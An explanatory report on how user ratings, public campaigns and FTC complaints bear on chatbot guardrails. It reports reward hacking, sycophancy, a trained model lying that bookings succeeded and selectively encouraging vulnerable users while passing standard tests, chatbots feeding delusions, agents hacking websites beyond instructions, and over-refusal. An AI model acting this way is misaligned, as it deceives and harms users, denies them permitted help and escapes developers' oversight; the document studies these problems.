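
The second step treats silence as a lack of love, whether the user was bored, busy, unaware of the button or in distress.

In the live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and its safety score also fell. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still typing.

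A simple formula helps to explain this. If only pleased users send hearts, then

P(heart) = P(pleased) × P(heart, given pleased)

Suppose 60% of replies please the user and one pleased user in 600 sends a heart, which gives the observed rate of 0.1%. Even if every reply pleased the user, the rate would rise only to about 0.17%. But a chatbot could double the rate without pleasing anyone more if it made pleased users twice as likely to send a heart. People often send one at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

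The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried filtering these examples out, but this barely helped, so they kept them and relied on the safety reward model to counteract them. The protection against harmful answers therefore came from paid annotators' judgements rather than users' ratings.

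Praise in ordinary conversations has a similar bias. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to find messages in which users praised or criticised an answer. The requests behind the praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Some of these users praised the model to talk it out of its guardrails. The size of the difference in toxicity is uncertain because the labelling model was only about 55% accurate at sorting messages into praise, criticism and neither. Anthropic has also found that risky conversations get better ratings, though its users were not necessarily trying to get around guardrails.

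Most criticism was not about refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses Liu and colleagues sampled and were about as common before criticism as before praise.

### A warning from simulated users

Before these results from Meta, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation what training on user ratings might do (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky actions such as trying drugs.

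The model learned to do whatever earned a thumbs up. When a booking failed, for example, it told the user the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings when the model reported it. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when the user wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and only 2% of them "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise the gameable users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change from the original model, so they did not detect the danger to gameable users.

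Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

The study involved no real users. The researchers chose the 2% as a setting, not as an estimate of how many people are vulnerable, and they designed the gameable users to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training can produce this selective behaviour, but it does not measure how often that happens.

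Later work with real users partly confirmed the warning. Han and colleagues' chatbot exploited its reward, though much more mildly. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be lonely or dependent. But the researchers compared types of conversation, not more and less vulnerable people, so their results cannot show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

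A later Meta project relied less on ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so they used trained annotators' preferences instead. They used predicted thumbs up only to help select training examples. A reward model built from user conversations still misled them about the twelfth version, which scored unusually well on it but engaged real users less.

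### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user ratings was an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model whose later withdrawal led to the Keep4o campaign. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

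The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, so the post does not establish that user ratings alone caused the failure.

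Ratings misled the company a second time when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The safety tests that could block a release had focused on malicious users, but a flattering model can also endanger users who mean no harm.

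User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend, also helped reveal the mistake. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so could catch advice that users come to regret.

### What users notice that automated judges miss

Developers would lose useful information if they responded to these problems by ignoring users and letting AI models grade the answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. The models tried to improve the answer with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not. For a small model, the figures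 were 53% and 26%.

An AI judge then compared the two improved answers. When only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer relying on the judge could conclude that complaints were useless and discard the information that had led to the fixes.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages, because another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed. On the real conversations, its verdicts agreed with a human check only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a parallel experiment with planted errors. Seeing feedback also helped both models in that experiment, although the large one could already fix 86% of the errors without it.

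The complaints in this study were also written comments, which can explain what is wrong. A thumbs down on a refusal does not show whether the request was harmful, so someone has to read the conversation to find out. Nie and colleagues had annotators read samples of real users' chats and judge whether each reply was a false refusal. Over the 15 versions, the estimated share of false refusals in user traffic fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. This method can find over-refusals that users did not rate.

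## Public complaints about refusals and about harm

A thumbs down shows a developer that a user was unhappy, but not why. Public complaints usually give a reason, and journalists and regulators can read them too. Two collections of complaints about ChatGPT are large enough to compare. One comes from Keep4o, the campaign on the social network X to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other is held by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

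### Removal, routing and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost the old model immediately. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

The next dispute was about a guardrail. Wu recounts that on 2 September OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat when the topic was sensitive or emotional. A subscriber who had campaigned to get GPT-4o back could therefore start telling it about a bereavement and receive the next reply from another model.

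On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

Of these three decisions, only the router was plainly a guardrail. Safety played some part in the others. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it had presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. But the company said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and newer models had improved.

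### How many people campaigned

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. The posts had 58 million views when Wu collected them. A petition to keep the model gathered about 22,000 signatures.

In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. This is a share of all users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Including them makes the campaign look tiny. Paying users had to select the model themselves, and the router might still override them. The share among users who could choose GPT-4o must have been higher, but OpenAI did not publish it.

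ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Assuming half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% of daily users would be 400,000 people. The accounts in Wu's collection equal less than 2% of that number, and the petition's signatures equal between 5% and 6%. Most of the people who still preferred GPT-4o probably never campaigned for it.

### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first wave of protest. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 and labelled their themes. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for example in creative work. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the researchers' ten labels.

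The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these are shares of posts, not people. Someone who wrote 20 posts about losing a friend counts 20 times. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may heighten their grief or anger.

Many of the complaints were about how OpenAI had made the change. One user compared the company to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Lai's evidence is that certain kinds of language appeared together in the same posts, which cannot establish what caused the protest.

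Wu's larger collection gives a lower figure for attachment. About 15% of all readable posts gave trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o. This was the most common reason, but only 40% of readable posts gave any reason. Lai's team also counted any expression of attachment, whereas Wu counted it only when the writer used it as an argument for keeping the model. Someone who posted only that they couldn't stop crying might appear in Lai's figure but not in Wu's.

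Wu also recorded what the campaigners asked for. Just under half of the readable posts made a specific demand, and some made several.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Undo changes to how the model behaves, including routing and safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
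| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term | 4% |
| Pay compensation or provide another specific remedy | 1% |

The third row is the closest to a complaint about guardrails, but it covers about 10% of readable posts, and some of those may concern changes unrelated to safety. A developer who treated all 61,846 posts as objections to guardrails would misread most of them.

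The percentages are provisional because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the labelling. Wu has so far checked the labels for reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not the labels for demands. For the six main reasons, agreement between one human researcher and the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect.

### Did newer models lose their empathy?

Campaigners often described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether the newer models had become less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. In each, a scripted user sends ten messages. The researchers ran every scenario five times on each of three OpenAI models and scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several measures.

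| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were significantly better at crisis detection (recognising danger signs and responding to them) but significantly worse at advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical decisions to professionals).

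In some scenarios, the gap between the models was larger than average. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, and the model failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's had barely moved.

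With five conversations per model, results for a single scenario are uncertain. The self-harm comparison had a p-value of 0.036, above the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers set for comparing pairs of models.

A language model did all the scoring, using EmpathyC, a commercial tool from the company that the first author founded. Keeman and Keeman disclose this and acknowledge that they had no human ratings to compare with the scores. They also cite research in which apologetic wording alone could sway AI judges of safety. Every model averaged almost 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the scale left little room to show a difference that users might feel.

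The test also differed from what the campaigners had experienced. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's interface for software developers, without ChatGPT's router. The scripted users had no shared history with the model. Someone who missed GPT-4o's humour, or its memory of a novel they were writing with it, could be right that the replacement was worse even if both models scored the same for empathy.

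The fall in advice safety is also open to interpretation, because the scoring penalises a model for giving advice that should come from a professional, even if a user might find it useful. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o, the model the campaigners loved, was more cautious on this measure, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64. The gap may reflect both dangerous advice from GPT-5-mini and the kind of help that critics of over-refusal want.

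Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remember GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. Their study did not test this, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, but there was no similar campaign for it. The researchers attribute this to fewer people having chatted with o4-mini. Their stronger point is that a person in crisis is poorly placed to notice that a chatbot has missed the crisis. A campaign of satisfied users would contain few complaints about missed crises, however often they happened.

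### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

A complaint to the FTC takes more effort than a post on X and gets no likes. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. The FTC uses them to spot fraud trends and decide what to investigate, but does not respond to each one.

Journalists have obtained several batches of these complaints through public records requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly one year. FedScoop's batch has about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Another batch has about 200 complaints that mention ChatGPT, from January 2023 to August 2025. The batches overlap in time, so adding them together could count the same complaint more than once.

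Many of the complaints concern ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, undisclosed usage limits and fake ChatGPT websites. Some of those filed under xAI are about cryptocurrency scams that merely used the company's name. Other complaints allege physical harm. Gizmodo mentions one about a puppy that became ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice, and another about a person whose skin burned after they followed ChatGPT's instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

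*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. In one, from March 2025, a mother in Utah said that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for it. The case is on record because she reported it for her son, who had no reason to complain if he believed what the chatbot was telling him.

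Others complained on their own behalf, usually after something had made them doubt what the chatbot told them. A user in Florida described using the chatbot for a long time in a way that felt like therapy and spiritual guidance, then realising that it had generated all of it. A user in Virginia in their early sixties had gone more than 24 hours without sleep because ChatGPT had told them that people were planning to assassinate them.

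A count of complaints that mention delusions will miss people who do not recognise their beliefs as delusions. A user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and their "soulprint" over about 18 days. An official sorting complaints by subject would probably file this one under intellectual property. Nobody can diagnose the user from a complaint, but it ends with a plea for help from someone who feels very alone.

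The FTC removes names from complaints before releasing them, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the complaints. Some may be exaggerated or mistaken. The seven allegations therefore don't establish that ChatGPT has harmed at least seven people.

The number of complaints may still greatly understate the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Pulitzer Center, 2026). The company called the estimate uncertain, and many of these users may already have been ill. But if ChatGPT made matters worse for only one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people, or 800 for every complaint.

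### Comparing the two collections

The ratio of 61,846 posts to seven complaints is almost 9,000 to 1. Counting accounts instead of posts, to compare people with people, reduces it to about 900 to 1. Even this ratio is a poor measure of how many people the two problems affected, because the collections cover different periods and people joined them in different ways. A campaign recruits members because seeing a post reminds other users that they can protest too, whereas nobody organises people in the middle of a delusion to write to the FTC. The campaign's hashtag also makes its posts easy to count.

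An agency can also influence which complaints it receives. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that the FTC had invited businesses and consumers to describe their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". A later count of complaints about political bias would partly reflect that invitation.

The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It issued subpoenas in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC did not tell the Associated Press what had prompted the investigation. In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked external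 websites, so those incidents became public without any consumer having to complain.

### How OpenAI loosened and tightened its restrictions

OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how much a vocal group of customers can achieve. The company later wrote that it had acted on feedback from paying subscribers, "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. It said their feedback also influenced the personality of later models, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds.

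The volume of complaints did not always decide the outcome, however. Posts peaked around the retirement in February 2026, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. It did give longer notice for some later retirements. Its *Model release notes* for May 2026 gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Fair notice was one of the campaign's demands, though OpenAI did not say the campaign was the reason.

OpenAI has changed its position on adult content more than once. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that verified adults would be able to generate erotica starting in December. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that the announcement came while OpenAI was under scrutiny for ChatGPT's effects on its users. Altman was confident that the company could keep minors out.

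OpenAI first moved the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode to early 2026 and then delayed it again, saying it was prioritizing improvements in intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). Later in March, the company shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. In September, there was still no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

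Staff, advisers and investors appear in neither collection of complaints. Someone who counted only users' posts would have expected OpenAI to loosen its rules and would have missed the people who stopped it from doing so.

OpenAI has also responded to complaints about refusals. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers. It also said that it had introduced software in most countries to predict which users were under 18. Age prediction could allow a company to loosen guardrails for adults while tightening them for children, if the predictions are correct.

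The tightening came in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version of the chatbot that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. OpenAI automatically moves every user it identifies as a minor to this version. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the children's media group Common Sense Media tested it in October and found that its guardrails did not work as promised. Testers can find such faults without a report from a teenager or parent.

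### People who both object and suffer harm

Some people are both annoyed customers and victims, so those labels do not separate the campaigners from the FTC complainants. FedScoop quotes a user who complained to the FTC about the removal of GPT-4o and reported uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat anything but soup. The user wrote that their psychiatrist had seen them improve with GPT-4o's help and had to adjust their medication after it disappeared. If this account is accurate, the user both objected to losing the model and was harmed by losing it. The complaint gives no sign that using the model had been harmful.

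Other campaigners may have been at risk from GPT-4o itself, like the fictional retiree in Keeman and Keeman's test. The same person can move from one group to the other. The user in Florida wrote that the experience had felt deeply personal and emotionally real. That user complained of emotional harm only after realising that the chatbot had generated the experience. If OpenAI had withdrawn the chatbot before then, the user might have protested to get it back.

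Nobody knows how many campaigners belong to both groups. The number can't be estimated by multiplying Lai's 27% by Wu's 6,270 accounts, which would give about 1,700 people. The 27% is a share of posts, many of which may come from a few prolific writers, and being attached to a chatbot is not the same as being harmed by it. To find out, researchers would have to ask campaigners about their health, ideally both before and after the change.

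### The campaigners' case

The campaigners had good arguments whether or not some of them were lonely, deluded or otherwise at risk. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which people had built their work around. One user, in a post studied by Lai's research team, wrote that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their creative business. A complaint in the FTC's files describes a similar loss, with 378 prompts to rewrite at an estimated 250 hours of work.

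Emotional attachment can also benefit users. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of the companion app Replika, whose relationships with the chatbot could be rewarding and improve their sense of wellbeing. The sample is small, and people who were hurt may have quit the app before anyone could interview them. But a developer that considers only the dangers of attachment will underestimate what users lose when it changes the model.

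Campaigners also objected to how people talked about them. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon, and later deleted the post. Some critics dismissed the campaigners as addicts. On that view, every objection is evidence of illness, and no user could give a valid reason for wanting the model back.

Most of the demands are compatible with strong guardrails. OpenAI could explain its decisions, give months of notice and help users move their work without making any model more permissive. Longer notice might even protect the most dependent users, who would probably find a sudden loss hardest.

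Routing is more difficult because users' interests conflict. A teenager whose signs of self-harm GPT-4o would have missed may benefit from the switch, while a grieving adult who is in no danger loses the conversation they chose. The adult can see what happened and complain about it, but the teenager may never know what GPT-4o would have missed. A notice at each switch would meet the demand for openness without turning the router off, though it would not satisfy users who want the right to refuse the switch.

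## People harmed by refusals who do not complain

Unlike the Keep4o campaigners, who told OpenAI what they had lost, some people who are harmed when a chatbot refuses to help them never tell anyone. They are missing from the complaints, as are people who are harmed by permissive outputs and stay silent. Few studies have looked for people harmed by refusals, and most of those studies are small.

### Refusals in mental health support

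*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot declines to engage with someone seeking emotional support. In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 worked in mental health, mostly as therapists, psychologists or psychiatrists. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking such support, so participants also rated written scenarios.

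Tang and colleagues based the seven scenarios on real accounts. They searched Reddit's mental health forums and the news and got 2,791 results, but only 18 were usable accounts of a chatbot refusing someone. Most of the Reddit posts about refusals were about human therapists, doctors or crisis services. They warn that their collection leans towards bad experiences, because people go online to share problems and seldom describe a conversation that went well. The scenarios can show how refusals go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

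Participants rated the psychological effect of each scenario from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, long-term effects averaged 4.07 and short-term effects 3.49. The researchers reported no significance tests. If each person counts as one rating, the standard error of the gap between professionals and users is about 0.5, larger than the gap of 0.43. The long-term ratings are predictions about people in a scenario, since nobody followed real users for months. The averages are close to neutral even though the scenarios came from mostly bad experiences.

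### Five stages of a refusal

The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They concluded that the harm depends on the refusal and on what happens before and after it, and they divided the experience into five stages.

The problem begins with what the user expects. One man had read newspaper stories about people befriending chatbots and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend, so he was furious when it would not discuss something. Professionals worried that nobody had defined the relationship between user and chatbot the way medicine has defined the one between doctor and patient. One suggested a warning, like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot has started to do harm.

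A chatbot that refuses a request may have misread it. One user remarked that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He began to wonder what it would do with his information. In another case, a user asked where to find methamphetamine. One professional said a clinician would first ask what the person needed, because a landlord might be accepting the drug instead of rent.

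The wording of a refusal can also hurt. Open refusals made one woman feel ashamed, as if she had raised something improper. She still preferred them to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage", because she could at least tell what had happened. A professional feared a depressed person would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Many refusals end with a suggestion to seek professional help. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend lived ten minutes from a crisis centre and later decided the advice had been right. The woman who felt ashamed feared that calling 988, the US crisis line, could bring the police to her door. She also found advice to "take a walk outside" hurtful because she has a disability. The professionals still generally supported referrals because they considered a chatbot's crisis advice too unpredictable.

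Some users accepted the refusal and others went elsewhere. One user understood that the chatbot was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A professional said clients often get upset when she has to report a suicide risk, but she can hope to rebuild their trust later. She doubted that a chatbot could do the same.

### Refusing to criticise repressive governments

Refusals can also affect what people can say in public. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, and Meta funds it through a trust.

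In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. It made each kind of request about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, and repeated each request five times. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Excluding technical failures, the Board had 13,524 responses.

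| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify or satirise violence against the authorities | 94% | 92% |

The gap appears only in requests for criticism. Its size is uncertain because the Board tested only ten places. Using a statistical model, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal increase between about 3-fold and 27-fold. The cause is also unknown, but it may be the training data, safety training or a deliberate rule. The Board wrote in English from an Australian internet address and used an interface for software developers with the extra content filters turned off, so users of the companies' own apps may get different results.

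An individual user would struggle to notice the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it could not write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it wrote one about Donald Trump all five times it was asked. A demonstrator in Brisbane who sees only the refusal may believe the explanation and have no reason to complain of unequal treatment. The people who would have read the flyer don't know it is missing. *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, relies on the Board's study and mentions no complaint from a user.

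### Refusals by identity and topic

Researchers can look for unequal treatment by changing only what a user says about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts identified the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others did not state an identity but were written in African American, Singaporean or standard American English.

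One model never refused, but the other, Google's Gemma 3 12B, refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were White. When users stated no identity, it refused about 5% of prompts in African American English, 4% of those in standard English and almost none in Singaporean English. Almost all the refusals in the study (1,705 of 1,743) were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. The unfinished sentences, rather than a guardrail, may have caused some of these, but the user would still have to try again.

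An audit can also discard the refusals it should count. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health histories, for example whether to rent them a room. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. It refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans in one set, and 58 and 33 in another.

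Many audits remove refusals before scoring answers for bias, which hides this difference. Including the refusals did not help, because the scoring tools that could tell answers apart usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased. One AI judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, which made the group with more refusals look better treated. The refusal counts also depended on how the researchers searched for refusals. If they had not allowed for curly apostrophes in "can't", they would have missed 20 refusals and found a gap of 38 to 33 instead of 58 to 33.

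There is less evidence on sexual health and abuse. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health worried that the systems might censor information on abortion and contraception. The study did not measure how often this happens. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B play women answering a survey about abortion. The model refused to play 75% of the women whose race was "Other" but 8.1% of the White women. However, these respondents were invented and were not asking for help.

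Survivors of domestic abuse also consult chatbots, but no one seems to have measured how often chatbots refuse their questions. Poor answers may be a bigger problem than refusals. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models' answers about abuse through phones and online accounts. Most of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe.

### How over-refusal tests work

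An over-refusal test set contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its makers choose sensitive topics, write or generate requests that sound dangerous, and remove any that are actually harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, two early sets. An AI model labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate was the share of responses labelled as either kind of refusal.

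A model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on such a test, so some tests also include requests that a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, has 141 prompts about biology and a separate group of 15 with no legitimate research or medical purpose. It expects a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the second group.

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by a search for refusal phrases and 20.9% when a judge assessed the responses. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

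The choice of prompts matters at least as much. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set designed to be difficult, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, according to the same paper. Anthropic says its own tests put Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. It also reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* says that nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI were refused. OpenAI says, based partly on difficult requests from real use, that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

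These figures do not measure how often ordinary users meet over-refusals, because test makers pick prompts that are tricky, however rare they are in practice. If one real request in 200 resembled those in OR-Bench-Hard, a refusal rate of 23.6% on them would affect only about 0.12% of all requests. An average can also hide a serious problem. A model that refuses 2% of prompts on nine topics and 80% on a tenth averages about 10%, but it will usually refuse anyone who needs help with the tenth topic. Most test prompts are also single messages, so they miss refusals that interrupt a long and personal conversation.

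### Why they stay quiet

Many people who are refused leave without complaining. Kireyev found that refusals by some models made users less likely to send another message, and cites earlier research in which about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure. Message counts cannot show whether the people who left found help elsewhere.

Others blame themselves, like the woman in Tang and colleagues' study who felt ashamed. *Same violence, different answer* notes that women in controlling relationships often already blame themselves for resisting. A survivor may therefore take a refusal as further proof that she is in the wrong. Fear of surveillance probably also keeps people from complaining. Someone who suspects the company of misusing a private conversation is unlikely to send it a complaint with that conversation attached.

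Some people never realise that the chatbot refused. *EmoRSS* (2026) examined responses to 128 harmless emotional requests and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no real answer to 30 of them and Qwen3 8B gave none to 18. A response can acknowledge the user's feelings without dealing with the request, and an automatic search for refusal phrases may also miss this kind of refusal. Users may also mistake a guardrail for a fault. Tang and colleagues had to include "stopped working" in their search terms because people often described refusals that way.

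### How much this weakens the case for stricter guardrails

People can dislike a refusal that did them no harm. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people true answers, false answers and, for most of them, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. The refusals were about uncertainty, not safety, but the result is a reason not to treat dissatisfaction as a measure of harm.

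The larger problem is that none of these studies followed people to find out whether a refusal left them worse off. Suppose a stricter guardrail blocks 1,000 more requests about medicines, and five of the answers would have contributed to a serious injury. The guardrail does more harm than good if more than five of the refusals lead to equally serious injuries, perhaps because someone delays treatment. Distinguishing an injury rate of 0.5% from one of 1% would take thousands of people, and Tang and colleagues had 13 users who had been refused. Those users had also volunteered for a study of chatbots, and people who gave up on chatbots after a refusal might never have joined it.

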